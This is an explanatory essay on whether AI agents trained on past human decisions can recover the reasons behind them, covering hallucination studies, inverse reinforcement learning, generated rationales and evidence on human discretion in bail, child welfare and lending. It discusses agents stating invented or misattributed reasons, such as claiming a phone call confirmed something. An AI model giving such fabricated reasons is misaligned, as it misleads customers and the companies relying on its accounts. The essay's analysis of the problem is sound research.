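Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled test. They trained a model on factual questions, some of which it could already answer and some of which it couldn't. Its accuracy on new questions, in per cent, closely followed the formula

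accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

where K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model had learned to answer. The model learned unknown facts slowly, so most of the harm came late. When half of the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training. When the answers to the unknown questions were replaced by "I don't know", the model answered 56% to 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, however long training lasted. The harm also spread to types of question that were not in the training set, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned to give answers without a basis in its knowledge. They tested only one model.

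*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model does when it lacks the answer. In one experiment with four-option questions, the answers to unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards the same split, while on familiar ones it still favoured the right answer. Labelling the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know" made the model give that response more often as test questions became less familiar. Assigning the same number of "I don't know" labels at random did not have this effect.

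Kang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning helps only with suitable rewards. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more if "I don't know" was penalized as much as a wrong answer, and declined to answer more often if "I don't know" wasn't penalized.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the claim. The researchers taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. If the harm came from a habit of answering without knowledge, the places' names shouldn't matter. But when the names were random codes, learning a million of these facts lowered accuracy on facts the model already knew by at most 4 percentage points. When the names were assembled from pieces of real place names, like "Bergadena", accuracy fell by 39 points. With 10,000 facts, the loss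 rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the invented names became more like real ones.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar facts stored earlier. In another experiment, they penalised the model for departing from its earlier predictions, which reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 and hardly affected how many new facts it learned. The model could still have learned a habit of guessing only about names that look like codes, although the steady rise makes this explanation less convincing.

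*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also found a mechanism other than a general habit. The researchers taught models about invented people. When every training fact of one type, such as each person's university, was new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The models paid less attention to the person's name in the question. A small amount of familiar material near the end of training largely reversed these effects.

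These results are easier to reconcile than they look because the studies tested different things. Kaplan and colleagues counted an answer as made up only if the model had answered the question correctly before training, so they measured damage to existing knowledge. Kang and colleagues tested what a model writes about something it never knew, and found that it copies the kind of answer that accompanied unfamiliar questions in training. The agent's message about a phone call fits their experiment better, since the agent never knew about the call. None of these studies used office records, so applying them to the manager's messages is an inference.

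Given this inference, the company could take a fairly easy precaution before training by replacing "as confirmed on your call" in the old messages with "reason not in the record", much as the researchers inserted "I don't know". This would probably not remove every invented reason, since the usual training objectives lead to errors even when the training data contain none, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows.

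## Inferring people's reasons from their recorded decisions

An agent can copy the manager's decisions without knowing why she made them. But it needs to know her reasons if a refused customer asks for an explanation or the company wants her policy written down for new staff. The agent may then give a misattributed reason, which is a stated or implied reason for a person's decision that was not their actual reason.

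### Why the records leave the reason open

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision depends on recorded facts and on unrecorded context.
2. Several combinations of rule and context would produce the same records.
3. So nobody can tell from those records alone which combination produced the decisions, or what the reason was.

In symbols, the manager's decision is a = D(x, u), where x stands for the facts on the form, u for the unrecorded context and D for her rule. The records show how often she approved each kind of customer:

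P(approved | x) = Σ P(u | x), summed over every u for which D(x, u) = approved

The records give only the left side of the equation. The right side has two unknowns, her rule and how common each kind of context is, and a change in one can offset a change in the other.

The table applies this to the 200 discount requests. In the favouritism column, the exceptions are invented, but nothing on the form contradicts them.

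| | She compensates for outages | She favours large customers |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Approve after a call, refuse otherwise | Approve large customers and refuse small ones, with rare exceptions |
| Unrecorded context | Calls about 80 large and 20 small customers | 20 large customers were behind on their bills, and 20 small ones had a friend in senior management |
| Large customers approved | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
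| Small customers approved | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Small customer hurt by the next outage, no friend in management | Approve after a call | Refuse |

If the requests are independent of each other, both explanations give the recorded decisions the same probability, 0.8¹⁶⁰ × 0.2⁴⁰. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations after seeing the evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities. Here the ratio is 1, so the records don't change the odds, and neither would 10,000 more of the same kind.

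The explanations differ in fairness, however. If the manager favours large customers, a small customer hurt by the same outage gets a worse answer because of its size. If she compensates for outages, size makes no difference once a call has confirmed the harm. (Account managers may phone more readily about large customers, which would also be unfair, but then the company would need to change their habits and not hers.)

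The company's next step also depends on why she made the exceptions. If it suspects favouritism, it might take away her power to make them. But if she was compensating customers for outages, that would leave customers hurt by outages without compensation.

Either premise can be false. The routine steps that T-Tech's system learned may depend on very little outside the operator's screen. The company may also have another record, such as an outage log, that distinguishes between the explanations. If most approved customers appear in the log and most refused ones don't, favouritism becomes a poor explanation. So the conclusion applies only to a particular set of records. Asking the manager might also settle the matter. A reason code on the form would help only if it were accurate, and in sales systems these codes can be misleading.

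### Inferring what a person wants from what she does

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's goals from her behaviour. They usually assume that people pursue their goals well, apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner can infer without that assumption.

In one formal model, a person has a reward function R, which scores each action by how much she wants it, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her habits, biases and errors. The planner and reward function together produce her policy π, so p(R) = π. The learner knows π completely and has to work out p and R.

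Their first theorem says that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects the two. The proof is very short: take the planner that produces π whatever the person wants. For the discount manager, all of these explanations fit:

- She wants nothing in particular, and her planner produces these decisions regardless.
- She wants to make exactly the decisions she makes, and always does what she wants.
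- She wants to make the opposite decisions, and always does what she wants least.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Anyone who can describe the policy can build the three explanations above with a few extra instructions, so they are among the simplest available. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases takes a longer program. It also has a twin of about the same length in which she wants the opposite. (The length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language that makes the right answer the shortest. The result is for languages that seem reasonable, which nobody has defined precisely.)

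Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is similar to the discount problem, but they hide no facts from the learner. Their result suggests that reasons can stay uncertain even when the records are complete. If the form had a field for the phone call, an analyst could see that the manager responds to calls, but not why. She might want to compensate customers, or to stop account managers complaining to her boss.

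### The objection from prior knowledge

Nobody seriously believes that the manager always does what she wants least. People infer each other's reasons every day. A language model has read a great deal about how businesses work, so it could reasonably guess that companies often give discounts after outages.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept much of this. They argue that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about people's goals or rationality, which it can't get from observing behaviour. People often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so they must share some of these assumptions. A model trained on human writing may well learn them.

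Such knowledge rules out absurd explanations, but it is much less useful for choosing between sensible ones. Suppose managers favour large customers at three out of four companies with records like these, and compensate for outages at the fourth. A model that uses these frequencies will give odds of 3 to 1 for favouritism at all four. Its best guess is right at three companies but wrong about this manager, and nothing in her records would change that guess.

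Research cited in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) suggests that language models assume people are more rational than they are. A model with this bias would tend to attribute a discount to a business reason when the manager gave it as a favour.

### Reasons written after the answer is known

Language models now write explanations for recorded human actions in large numbers. An early form of the technique was for questions with correct answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted to teach a model to reason step by step without asking people to write thousands of worked examples. Their method repeats these steps:

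1. The model writes a rationale, meaning a chain of reasoning, and an answer for each question.
2. If the answer is right, the researchers keep the rationale.
3. If it is wrong, they show the model the correct answer as a hint and ask for a new rationale. They call this step rationalization.
4. They remove the hint and train the model on all the rationales that led to correct answers, as if it had needed no help.

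A model trained this way scored 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, compared with 68.8% when trained without the rationalization step and 60.0% when trained on the answers alone.

One question in the test asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The answer is "grocery cart", and a rationale is good if it shows why that is correct, even if it doesn't describe what any particular person was thinking. But an explanation of the manager's decision has to describe what she was thinking, and a good argument for giving the discount may have had nothing to do with why she gave it.

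Zelikman and colleagues also warn that the method produces many poor rationales when there are only two possible answers, because a model can guess the right one. The choice between "approve" and "refuse" is one such case. In a small test, people were 74% more likely to prefer the model's rationales to ones written by people. Zelikman and colleagues think this reflects how hard it is to get good rationales from people, not that the model has reached human level. The result is also a reason not to judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds.

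### Generated thoughts for recorded computer work

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to recordings of people using computers. The team collected 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, averaging 18.6 steps each. Models trained directly on the recorded screens and actions had a success rate of only 4.4% on a standard set of computer tasks, so the team had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write an "inner monologue" for each step.

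The model that wrote these thoughts received the goal, the earlier steps, the screenshots and the code for the person's action. A red marker showed where the person had clicked. The thoughts then became training data for an agent that has to think before it acts. One model's success rate was 11.5% with a shorter style of thought from previous work and 15.3% with longer thoughts that included checks for earlier mistakes.

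The checks that Wang and colleagues describe compare the action with the screenshots, the code and the generated thought, but they don't compare the generated thought with what the person was thinking. This probably matters little for most of these tasks, because the people who recorded them also wrote down the goal. If the goal is to insert a table into a slide and the person opens the "Insert" menu, they are unlikely to have another reason for opening it.

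Adding generated reasoning to recorded actions has become more common. *CUA-Suite* (2026) notes that raw recordings capture what a user did but not why. It uses the OpenCUA method to add an average of 194 words of generated reasoning to each step.

Online shopping is closer to the discount desk, since shoppers don't normally state a goal and much of what influences them happens away from the screen. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) describes a log of 230,965 actions by Amazon customers, with reasoning written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for each action. *Customer-R1* (2025) uses a smaller dataset, with 5,856 recorded actions and 207 reasons from the shoppers themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the missing reasons based on the web page and the action taken, with real shoppers' reasons as examples. The paper calls these generated reasons "plausible supervisory signals",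 which is fair because nobody had asked the shoppers about those actions.

The instructions to the model in *Shop-R1* (2025) give only one reason for closing the browser: "it means that you didn't find any desired product". But a shopper might also leave because the phone rang, or because payday is next week. Most sessions in the Amazon log (27,433 of 31,865) ended without a purchase. If a model learned from such data that leaving always means disappointment with the products, it might recommend a wider range to a shop whose real problem was its delivery charge.

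### Checks against people's real reasons

No one appears to have compared a large set of model-generated reasons for recorded office decisions with the decision-makers' own reasons. The shopping data allow a small-scale comparison. *OPeRA* (2025) collected shoppers' own reasons at the moment they acted and used them to test how well models predict a shopper's next action and the reason for it. The full dataset has 604 reasons for 28,904 recorded actions, or about 2%.

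The closest check on inferred reasons comes from interface design. *ClearFairy* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that follows designers as they work and talk aloud. When a designer's explanation is thin, the assistant asks a question or suggests a reason. In a study, twelve professional designers accepted 85% of the suggested reasons, either unchanged or after revising them.

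This is encouraging, but the assistant had the designers' spoken explanations and their answers to its earlier questions, which is much more than a log of actions. People may also accept a suggested reason that wasn't their real one. Wang cites experiments in which researchers secretly switched the outcome of people's choices, and the people then gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made. Some designers said the suggestions helped them recall deeper reasons, but the acceptance rate alone doesn't distinguish reasons they remembered from ones that merely sounded right.

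Another approach tests a proposed reason without asking the person. *Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody who orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" is consistent with the order but would better explain ordering water. "I like orange juice" explains the choice more directly. The method gives a model the situation and a proposed reason, hides the action, and asks the model to reproduce it. The reason scores higher the closer the result is to what the person did.

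Researchers inferred and scored reasons for what people said in US Supreme Court hearings, British parliamentary questions, podcasts and Reddit discussions. They then used the best-scoring reasons as examples for predicting what the same people would say next. Leaving out ties, these predictions beat ones based on ordinary after-the-fact reasons 54.7% of the time. When the researchers trained a model to write better-scoring reasons, its predictions won up to 70% of the time.

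The method would reject a weak explanation of a discount, such as "the customer asked politely". But it can't tell whether the manager approved the discount because they favour large customers or because an outage hurt this one, since a model given either reason will predict an approval. Zhu and colleagues say that a high score doesn't establish that the reason is the person's own.

Wang therefore separates predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. A researcher who claims to explain a decision should state exactly what supposedly led the person to make it, then find evidence that a system inventing plausible reasons would fail to match. In the discount example, the researcher could look at large customers who had no outage, because the two explanations predict different decisions for them.

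### Evidence that a model can explain experts better than they can

The strongest evidence for the opposite view comes from mathematics tutoring. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a model could work out from expert tutors' replies what makes those replies good. They preregistered the study, filing their plans publicly.

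The material came from a dataset that Wang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. Each item contains the last four messages of a real online lesson with a child in first to fifth grade, ending with the child's mistake. It also includes the novice tutor's original reply and a reply that an expert teacher wrote later. The researchers had separately interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide the intention behind it.

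Cho and colleagues gave 320 of these dialogues, with both replies, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. They asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking as a list of steps. In one variation, the model had to use exactly three steps, like the experts' guide, and in another it saw no dialogues.

The researchers then recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, 100 for each of five groups, and excluded those who failed an attention check or ignored the instructions. Four of the five groups received guidance. All participants saw the same three examples of expert replies and then wrote replies to five new mistakes.

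GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows the average gap between the scores of the expert's and the novice's replies on the same dialogue, after adjusting for differences such as age and education. A negative gap means the novices' replies scored higher.

| Guidance | People | Gap to experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.843 | 0.126 to 1.561 |
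| Model's, without dialogues | 85 | 0.482 | −0.242 to 1.207 |
| Model's, from dialogues, three steps | 94 | 0.463 | −0.253 to 1.180 |
| Experts' own account | 87 | 0.429 | −0.277 to 1.134 |
| Model's, from dialogues, any number of steps | 91 | −0.088 | −0.784 to 0.607 |

Novices given the model's unrestricted guidance did better than every other group. Their gap was 0.517 points smaller than that of novices given the experts' own account (p < 0.01). When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, the same kind of guidance again worked better than the experts' account, by 0.246 points, and the resulting replies also did better than the experts' actual replies.

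The model did learn something from the dialogues. GPT-4o's replies were poor and inconsistent when the guidance came from one to three dialogues, and consistently good when it came from more. Guidance from dialogues also produced more useful replies than general teaching tips from two university websites. Two newer Claude models gave broadly similar results for the model-written replies, but an older, weaker one did not.

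GPT-4o's ratings may be biased because it also wrote the guidance. To check this, Cho and colleagues had eight people with tutoring experience rate 40 replies without knowing where they came from. Their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's, with a correlation of 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness. Using another company's model, xAI's Grok, as the rater led to similar conclusions. Nobody measured whether the children would have learned more.

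The model's guidance improved on the experts' account mostly in tone. The novices' gap in caring was 0.818 points smaller, while the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The model's guidance is to begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement. About 60% of the replies by novices who received it began with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' guide lists encouraging the child as one of many options, so a beginner could easily overlook it.

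The layout of the experts' guide may therefore explain part of its poor result. When Cho and colleagues limited the model to three steps as well, its guidance did no better than the experts'. The general teaching tips did at least as well on caring as the guidance from dialogues, so a model may not need to study experts to learn caring.

The study still gives good evidence that a model can draw useful guidance from what experts do, and that this guidance can help beginners more than the experts' own account. It doesn't establish that the experts were following the model's eight steps when they wrote their replies. This hardly matters for training a new tutor, because advice can be good without describing anyone's thinking. It does matter when a customer asks why a manager refused a discount, because the customer wants the true reason.

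### Tacit skill and missing facts

The experts in the tutoring study wrote their replies to the same short dialogues that GPT-4o read. They may have been unable to say how they chose their words, but they had no unrecorded phone calls to rely on, and the model had everything they had seen of the lesson. The result therefore need not contradict the argument that records leave reasons open.

Cho and colleagues also excluded test dialogues with missing facts, keeping only the 122 of 280 in which the four messages stated the whole mathematics problem. In the others, neither a person nor a model could have worked out what the child had been asked to do.

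In the notation used above, the expert's reply is D(x), because the record contains every relevant fact. Her skill is the rule D, which she can't fully put into words. More dialogues helped because each one revealed a little more of that rule. The manager's decision is D(x, u), where u is missing from the record. Her rule is easy to describe ("approve if the account manager has confirmed the harm"), but more examples don't supply u.

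The novice tutors, though, wrote their original replies during live lessons, so they had probably seen more than the last four messages. If a child had been close to tears ten minutes earlier, a tutor might have let a mistake pass. A model reading only those four messages could take this for a teaching method or for carelessness.

Many office decisions depend on both a fact missing from the record and a skill that the decision-maker can't fully explain. A manager may be good at hearing whether an account manager is exaggerating on a call, without being able to say how she does it. If the company recorded 200 of these calls and stored them with her decisions, a model might learn to describe better than she could what convinces her. Without the recordings, the model can't learn this, because it never hears what she is responding to.

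## Whether the unrecorded context made the decisions better

An agent that can't hear the phone calls will sometimes disagree with the manager, but that disagreement hurts the company only if she was right. Suppose a discount is worth giving only to customers the outage hurt, because the others would renew anyway. Three different managers could each have approved 80 large customers and 20 small ones, leaving the same 200 records. One approves customers whose calls confirm that the outage hurt them. Another approves customers who ask when she is in a good mood. The third approves customers who have a friend at the company. Suppose also that mood and friendship are unrelated to which customers the outage hurt.

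| Who decides | Discounts given | Discounts that reach customers the outage hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Manager who relies on calls | 100 | 100 |
| Manager who follows her mood | 100 | 68 on average |
| Manager who favours friends | 100 | 68 on average |
| Agent that approves all large customers and no small ones | 100 | 80 |

The outage hurt 80% of the large customers and 20% of the small ones, so a manager who follows her mood gives the discount to 64 large and 4 small customers who needed it. The agent makes the same decision as each manager on 160 of the 200 requests. Its decisions are worse than those of the manager who relies on calls, but better than those of the other two.

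### Information, noise and bias

Private information is what the decision-maker knows but the record doesn't include. It is useful if it helps predict how the decision will turn out. The worry behind a 4 am blood test in the Boston hospitals was probably useful in this sense.

Noise is variation in decisions that has nothing to do with the merits of the case. Ludwig and Mullainathan use the word when a judge treats similar cases differently from one day to the next. Bias repeatedly favours or harms the same kind of person. Over many requests, the effects of a manager's moods even out across her customers, but her friends keep getting discounts.

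Bias can also protect the person who decides. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for mistakes. If so, some judges without a recommendation had been strict partly to avoid blame, a reason they would not write in a court file.

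A manager's decision to give a discount may be influenced by a phone call, a headache or a friendship, and all three can leave the same record. To tell them apart, someone has to check later outcomes to see whether, among customers with identical forms, the manager chose the ones who needed the discount.

### Selective labels and bail

Often the outcome is visible only if the decision went one way, which is known as the selective labels problem. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether he would have missed his court date or been arrested again if released.

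Bail is otherwise a good field for this question because the law gives judges a narrow goal, which is to release most defendants while keeping such misconduct low. Judges may consider only information relevant to that risk. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) found that an algorithm could do substantially better than judges working alone, who released many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

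A judge who can see an algorithm's score might still improve on it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges often override the score. A judge who releases few people will see little misconduct however badly she chooses, so they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, building on the approach of Kleinberg and colleagues. They dealt with the missing outcomes as follows:

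1. Choose a cutoff on the risk score and look only at defendants at or below it, whom the algorithm would release.
2. Compare judges on these defendants. Chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so the judges see similar people, but some release more of them than others. Suppose one judge releases 80% and 10% of those commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and the figure is 11%. Extending the line to 100% gives 12%, an estimate for the case in which everyone below the cutoff goes free.
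3. Repeat this for many cutoffs, and compare each judge with the algorithm at the cutoff that matches her own release rate.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by tossing a coin to decide when to override. The results were similar with other ways of extending the line, with other definitions of misconduct, and within groups of defendants divided by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

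The good judges may have known something that wasn't in the file, or they may have read the file better. To find out which, Angelova and colleagues trained a new algorithm to predict each group's release decisions from the recorded information, which is essentially behavioural cloning. The good judges did better than the algorithm trained on their decisions, so what they added from outside the file was useful. What the poor judges added was noise or bias, since they did worse than the algorithm trained on theirs. Likewise, in the discount table, the size-based agent does worse than the manager who relies on calls but better than the one who follows her mood.

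The other evidence on the judges' behaviour is more tentative, but it gives some idea of what went wrong. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the poor judges became much more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. They also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. In a survey about when to require money for bail, they placed far more importance than the good judges did on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The two groups were similar in age, politics and experience, although the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

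So for most judges in this city, discretion mostly adds noise, but there is a minority for whom it does not, which the average alone would not have shown.

### Child welfare screeners and a faulty score

Screeners at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Callers may tell them things that no database contains. Since August 2016, screeners have also seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from administrative records about the family. If the model rates a child among the most likely to need placement outside the home, the screener must get a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

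A technical fault then created a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the screen sometimes showed a different score from the one the model would have given with correct data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the model was introduced.

The screeners used the score but sometimes departed from it. Their overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%, but the rate for cases in the top category rose from 58% to 71%. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. When the screen showed a mandatory investigation label, they investigated 66% of cases overall and 57% of those where the label was an error. They rarely corrected scores that were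 too high, except in the top band.

Later outcomes support their choices. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case for the family. Among investigated families in the band from 11 to 15, social workers opened cases for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The screeners' advantage may have come from the phone call or from the county's database, where they could look up the correct records, and the data can't separate the two explanations. If they used the database, the context was recoverable, and repairing the queries would give the model the same advantage. The standard for a "correct" score also consists entirely of recorded data, so screeners who agreed with it may only have read the file. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families they screened out.

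This is therefore good evidence that people catch a model's errors when they have another source of information, but weaker evidence that the source was unrecorded. De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that these screeners had learned to read the raw records before the score existed. People who start the job with a score on the screen may be worse at noticing a wrong one.

### Loans that looked the same on paper

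Lenders distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, from soft information, which is difficult to document or verify, such as a loan officer's suspicion that an applicant is about to lose her job or that somebody has inflated the value of a house. One way to test whether soft information matters is to see what happens when lenders stop collecting it.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that this happened with American subprime mortgages between 1997 and 2006. Lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors (securitization), who saw only a loan's reported characteristics and so couldn't pay more for one that a careful officer had checked. As a simplified example, suppose a check costs c and saves the lender an average of L on each loan it keeps. A lender that sells a share α of its loans then gains at most (1 − α)L − c per loan by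 checking. If L is $400 and c is $100, checking stops being profitable once the lender sells three-quarters of its loans.

In a 2009 draft, Rajan and colleagues report that credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. Lenders were using less and less of their other knowledge to set rates. A statistical model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 predicted too few defaults on later loans, and its errors grew as securitization spread. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and large loans relative to the value of the house, for whom lenders' other knowledge is most valuable. They were smaller for loans with full documentation of income and assets.

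Falling house prices don't explain all of the error. The model also predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising, and about half of the error remained after Rajan and colleagues adjusted for house prices and regularly refitted the model. They also fitted a model to part of the early period and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000. Its average error was close to zero, so the original model didn't fail merely because the loans were new to it.

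Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, found a similar result at a single bank after it began rewarding loan officers for finding new business. The officers made 31% more loans, and the loans were 15% larger. The recorded characteristics of approved borrowers did not change, but their default rate rose by 24%, and the bank's default model lost its predictive power. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers were overlooking unfavourable soft information.

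In both studies, the model had worked partly because officers had already turned away bad risks for reasons that weren't in the file. A company that replaces those officers with an agent loses that screening. The agent may then approve people whose files look exactly like those of past borrowers but who default far more often.

### Letting lenders adjust a model's decision

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran the opposite test by giving people more room to use what they know. They studied 428 firms that sell goods on credit to other firms, all of which received recommended credit limits from a scoring company's model. In December 2018, a randomly chosen half also got an on-screen slider to raise or lower the limit "to incorporate your expertise and private information".

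The firms with the slider moved away from the model's recommendation by 18% more than the others did. They shifted credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, without lending more in total. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in their portfolios than in the comparison group's.

The gain came almost entirely from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones that used social media, the model alone did just as well. So the value of the staff's knowledge depended on how much information was available to the model without it.

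Customers with many competing suppliers paid worse when lenders had the slider, but those lenders' orders also grew by 68% more. Costello and colleagues suggest that the lenders deliberately accepted more risk to win sales, although the data on orders don't show which customers placed them. If so, a test based only on late payments would have counted a business decision as an error.

The experiment was short. Firms without the slider could already depart from the recommendations to some extent, so it measures only the effect of a little more discretion. The researchers did not preregister the subgroups, and Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

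### Information, favouritism and fatigue at one lender

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, measured all of these influences at one small-business lender in China. The company let an AI system decide alone from 2021 to mid-2023, but brought people back when a cap on interest rates made the system reject too many applicants. The system now analyses over 20,000 variables, using language models where applicable, and recommends whether to lend and on what terms. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

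Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each of 18,490 loans from 2024 under the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit under the system's terms. The officers earned about 0.5 yuan less per 100 yuan lent on average, but they did better than the system on 52% of the loans. The difference varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.78 yuan. The table shows how the officers' contribution changed in particular circumstances.

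| Circumstance | Kind of influence | Share of loans | Change in yuan per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer notes that family will support the borrower | Information | 7.7% | +0.86 |
| Officer notes an explanation for a lawsuit | Information | 8.3% | +0.60 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | Favouritism | 5.0% | −1.05 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | Pressure to meet targets | 55.1% | −0.70 |
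| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | Complexity | 38.3% | −1.39 |
| Decision falls in the half hour before dinner | Fatigue | 8.0% | −0.37 |

According to one note, an applicant with a pending lawsuit was the plaintiff. That makes a difference to the risk, and an officer can learn it by asking. But the circumstances that made decisions worse mattered more overall. Depending on the version of the calculation, complexity and fatigue accounted for 33% to 38% of what the analysis could explain, favouritism and targets for 14% to 18%, and soft information for 9% to 10%.

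From July 2024, the company judged officers on how many loans they approved and how many of those loans defaulted, with equal weight on each. Several kinds of soft information then added more to profit than before, and a shared home town no longer had a measurable effect. But the effect of fatigue appeared only after the change, perhaps because careful decisions are more tiring. The value of a half-hour conversation to the company therefore depended on what the company rewarded.

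These estimates also have the selective labels problem, because the data contain no applicants the officers refused. The system had recommended rejecting 61% of the approved applicants, and nobody knows whether they would have accepted its terms, which often included very high interest rates. Using the lender's average rate for these loans instead of the system's rates led to similar conclusions.

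### What decides between the two positions

Other comparisons in lending favour the algorithm more clearly. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with car loans in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The underwriters did equally well on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider where they had more reason to put their own interests first.

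Private information doesn't guarantee a better decision, because a person can lose its benefit by misreading the recorded facts. Liu studied more than 30,000 loans by a Chinese lender whose officers made phone calls to gather soft information, and a machine-learning rule still outperformed the officers. They used fewer of the recorded facts than the rule did and gave too much weight to the striking ones.

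Angelova and colleagues review studies from hiring and medicine, and the findings are just as divided. Hiring managers who often overruled recommendations hired worse employees. Many doctors who departed from guidelines for a common heart-rhythm disorder did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Radiologists who received an algorithm's predictions were no more accurate on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient.

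The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. Discretion tends to help when a person has a source of information that the model lacks, as with companies that have little information about them online, and when that person gains from a good outcome and not just from a quick approval. It tends to harm when the model already has most of the relevant facts and the person is influenced by fatigue, friends or fear of blame. The result depended on the individual judge in bail decisions, and probably on access to correct data, whatever the source, in child welfare.

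How a company asks people to use their judgement may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

Better models will compare more favorably with human decision-makers, since they can use more of what the records contain. The Chinese lender's system already used language models, but it made its recommendation before the officer spoke to the applicant, so it couldn't use anything from their conversation.

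### Matching past decisions and making good ones

Behavioural cloning rewards an agent for agreeing with past decisions, whether or not they were good. Suppose the manager relies on phone calls, and the company adds the phone log to the agent's inputs. The agent then agrees with her on 200 requests instead of 160, and 100 of its discounts reach customers the outage hurt, up from 80. If the manager instead follows her mood, and the company adds an input that reveals it, such as the time of day, agreement again rises from 160 to 200, but the number of discounts that reach those customers falls from 80 to 68. A company that tracked only agreement would judge the two changes equally successful.

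This could easily happen by accident, since almost every record has a timestamp. An agent trained on the Chinese lender's decisions might learn to approve loans at half past four the way a tired officer does.

Training on outcomes instead of decisions avoids this fault but runs into selective labels. In the manager's old records, every small customer who got a discount had been hurt by the outage. An agent that studied how those customers responded would conclude that discounts work well for small customers, and would waste them on small customers who had no outage. To correct this, it would need outcomes for requests that the manager would have refused. Comparing strict and lenient managers could supply some of these, as it did for the bail judges. The company could also approve a few requests at random and track the results, though some of those discounts would be wasted.

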